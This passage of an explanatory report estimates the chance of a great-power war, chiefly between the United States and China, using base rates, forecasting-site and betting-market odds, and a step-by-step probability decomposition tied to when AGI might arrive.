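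Clare gives some weight to each view. A simple version of this approach starts with a 65 percent chance that the annual risk is still 2 percent and a 35 percent chance that it fell to 0.4 percent after 1945. Seventy-seven years of peace are much more likely if the risk fell (73 percent) than if it did not (21 percent), so they lower the chance that the risk is still 2 percent to about 35 percent. The chance of a great-power war in the next 77 years is then about 45 percent, which matches Clare's estimate for 2023 to 2100. His overall estimate of the chance before 2050, which also allows for current tensions, is about one in three.

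### What forecasters expected

Forecasts of particular wars can use information that base rates leave out, such as the state of China's armed forces. Many come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Its main question on war between the United States and China is *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021), by the users MetaculusOutlooks and TomL. Another Metaculus question, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) by the user casens, covers several dates.

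Polymarket users instead bet real money on whether an event will happen, and the price of a bet can be read as a rough probability. Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026) reports Polymarket's odds of an invasion of Taiwan, and Polymarket's *US x China Military clash before 2027?* covers any exchange of fire between Chinese and American forces. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* is a similar market that uses play money. The Metaculus figures below are about a year old.

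| Event | Chance | Source and sample | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2027 | 2.5% | Metaculus, 294 people | November 2025 |
| US–China war before 2035 | 15% | Metaculus, 575 people | November 2025 |
| US–China war before 2050 | 15% | Metaculus, 60 people | November 2025 |
| Full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2028 | 10% | Metaculus, 886 people | November 2025 |
| Full-scale blockade of Taiwan before 2030 | 40% | Metaculus, 90 people | November 2025 |
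| Full-scale blockade of Taiwan before 2035 | 70% | Metaculus, 90 people | November 2025 |
| Invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2026 | 9% | Polymarket, $19.6 million traded | April 2026 |
| US–China exchange of fire before 2027 | 7% | Polymarket, $112,062 traded | Undated |
| Full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030 | 32% | Manifold, play money | Undated |

Some of these estimates are inconsistent. A 15 percent chance of war before 2035 and the same chance before 2050 would mean there was no risk between those dates. The most likely explanation is that different people answered the two questions.

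Combining older forecasts produces another mismatch. Earlier in 2025, Metaculus gave a 35 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2035. Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) put the chance of an American military response at 65 percent. Multiplying them gives a 23 percent chance of fighting between China and the United States over Taiwan alone, compared with the 15 percent forecast for a war between them over any issue. A brief exchange of fire might not count as a war, which could explain some of the gap. The war forecast has also changed considerably. It was 9 percent when 433 people had answered.

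Market odds for unlikely events are often too high. If a market puts the chance of an invasion at 3 percent, someone who bets against it can earn only about 3 percent, and has to leave the money in the market until it closes. Few people bother, so the price often stays too high.

The wording of a forecasting question can matter more than the forecast. Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, counted any war between two of the ten countries with the largest military budgets. The median forecast was 2048 in March 2023, and the final median was July 2035. But Metaculus settled the question in April 2024, apparently because Ukraine's spending on its defence against Russia had put Ukraine in the top ten. Nineteen people answered a question with a different definition, and their median forecast was 2045.

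The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported in October that American officials thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 unlikely. They gave reasons unrelated to AI, citing delays in China's military preparations and Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election. They thought the risk might rise if Taiwan's ruling party won again.

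Experts rarely publish probabilities of a great-power war. In the Council on Foreign Relations' annual survey, foreign-policy experts put the chance of a crisis between China and Taiwan in 2026 at 50 percent. A crisis can end without a war, so this estimate is consistent with the much lower odds of an invasion.

The public is more pessimistic. Cyprus Mail's *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (2026) cites polls in which 46 percent of Americans and 40 percent of Germans thought a world war likely within five years. These figures are shares of respondents and do not show how likely each person thought war was.

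### Estimates conditional on AGI

Almost nobody has published a probability of great-power war that depends on whether AGI arrives. Forecasting sites can collect conditional estimates of this kind. In *US Says Will Use Nukes to Defend Taiwan?*, Aldred (2024) asked for the chance of a US–China war before 2035 if the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, and if it did not. The 22 people who answered gave about 5 percent in each case. Those answers imply an overall chance of about 5 percent, but the main Metaculus question later stood at 15 percent. With so few respondents, the result is weak evidence about the effect of nuclear threats, and a question about AGI would need a much larger group.

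It would also be hard to interpret. Suppose forecasters thought war more likely if AGI arrived by 2030. They might expect AGI to cause the war, or they might think governments would reach AGI by 2030 only if they were already bitter rivals.

Burdette and Demelash make the most careful judgement, but they give it in words rather than as a number. Their phrase, "low in absolute terms", could mean 1 percent to one reader and 10 percent to another. American intelligence officers had the same problem in 1951, when they wrote of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

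Oscar Delaney's figures for IAPS come closest to a numerical estimate. His first two probabilities for MAIM multiply to a 42 percent chance that China would effectively attack an American bid for superintelligence. This does not necessarily contradict a "low" chance of war, because it includes cyberattacks and sabotage, which might never lead to war.

### Building an estimate from its parts

One way to estimate the chance of war is to divide the path to it into steps and multiply their probabilities. The figures in this table are invented, and they cover only an attack by a state that is behind in the race to AGI. Each figure is the probability of that step if all the steps above it have happened.

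| Step | First guess | Every guess doubled |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's leaders expect AGI to leave them dominated | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| They see a window for an attack | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| They think an attack would work | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| They choose force | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The attack ends in a major war | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **All five** | **About 0.4%** | **About 11.5%** |

Doubling all five guesses multiplies the result by 32, and raising each by half gives about 2.7 percent, more than seven times the original figure. Sensible analysts who disagree only moderately about each step could therefore disagree about whether the danger is remote or serious. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but an analyst who is generally too optimistic about governments will probably guess too low at every step.

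The calculation is more useful for comparing policies. If the leading state dispersed its data centres and the chance that its rival thought an attack would work fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the total risk would fall by two-thirds, whatever the other numbers were. This assumes that dispersing the data centres would not affect the other steps, for example by making the rival more afraid.

The steps are not independent. Leaders who are terrified of a rival's AGI will probably be quicker to see a window, readier to believe that an attack would work and more willing to order one. An analyst who estimates each step separately, for an average government, will miss this. Suppose that half of the governments that expect domination are calm and half are alarmed. The chances of the three middle steps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 for the calm governments, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.35 for the alarmed ones. The averages are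 still 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the table, but the total risk rises from about 0.4 to 0.8 percent, with nearly all of it coming from the alarmed governments.

The dependence can also reduce the risk. Leaders might expect an attack to work because they have found a covert way to sabotage the rival, and covert sabotage is less likely than bombing to lead to a major war.

Dividing the path to an event into more steps can make almost any event look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. An even chance at each stage gave him about a 2 percent chance overall. Trump won the nomination, partly because success at one stage made success at the next more likely. An estimate of the chance of war over AGI could be too low for the same reason, and it would also need to count other routes to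 war, such as an attack by the leading state to preserve its monopoly.

### Forecasters' record on AI

Many estimates of the risk of war depend, at least implicitly, on when AGI will arrive, and forecasters have often expected AI to progress too slowly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term dangers with 169 participants, including experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

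Both groups underestimated AI progress on one of the best-known AI questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Some forecasters have overestimated AI progress, however. Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted.

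A forecast of war that assumes AGI is decades away leaves out most of the danger that AGI might add. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a US–China war before 2035 is 10 percent without AGI and 20 percent with it. The overall estimate is 12 percent if the forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of AGI by then, but 18 percent if that chance is 80 percent. The Metaculus forecasts in the table date from a year before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, so they may need a similar correction.

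Burdette and Demelash's judgement needs less correction for earlier AGI, because they asked what would happen if rapid progress towards AGI continued. Karl Mueller's case for restraint is more vulnerable, because it relies partly on AGI taking years to spread. A forecaster who agreed with Sarah Kreps that AGI would help governments avoid crises would lower their estimate of the chance of war if they expected AGI sooner.
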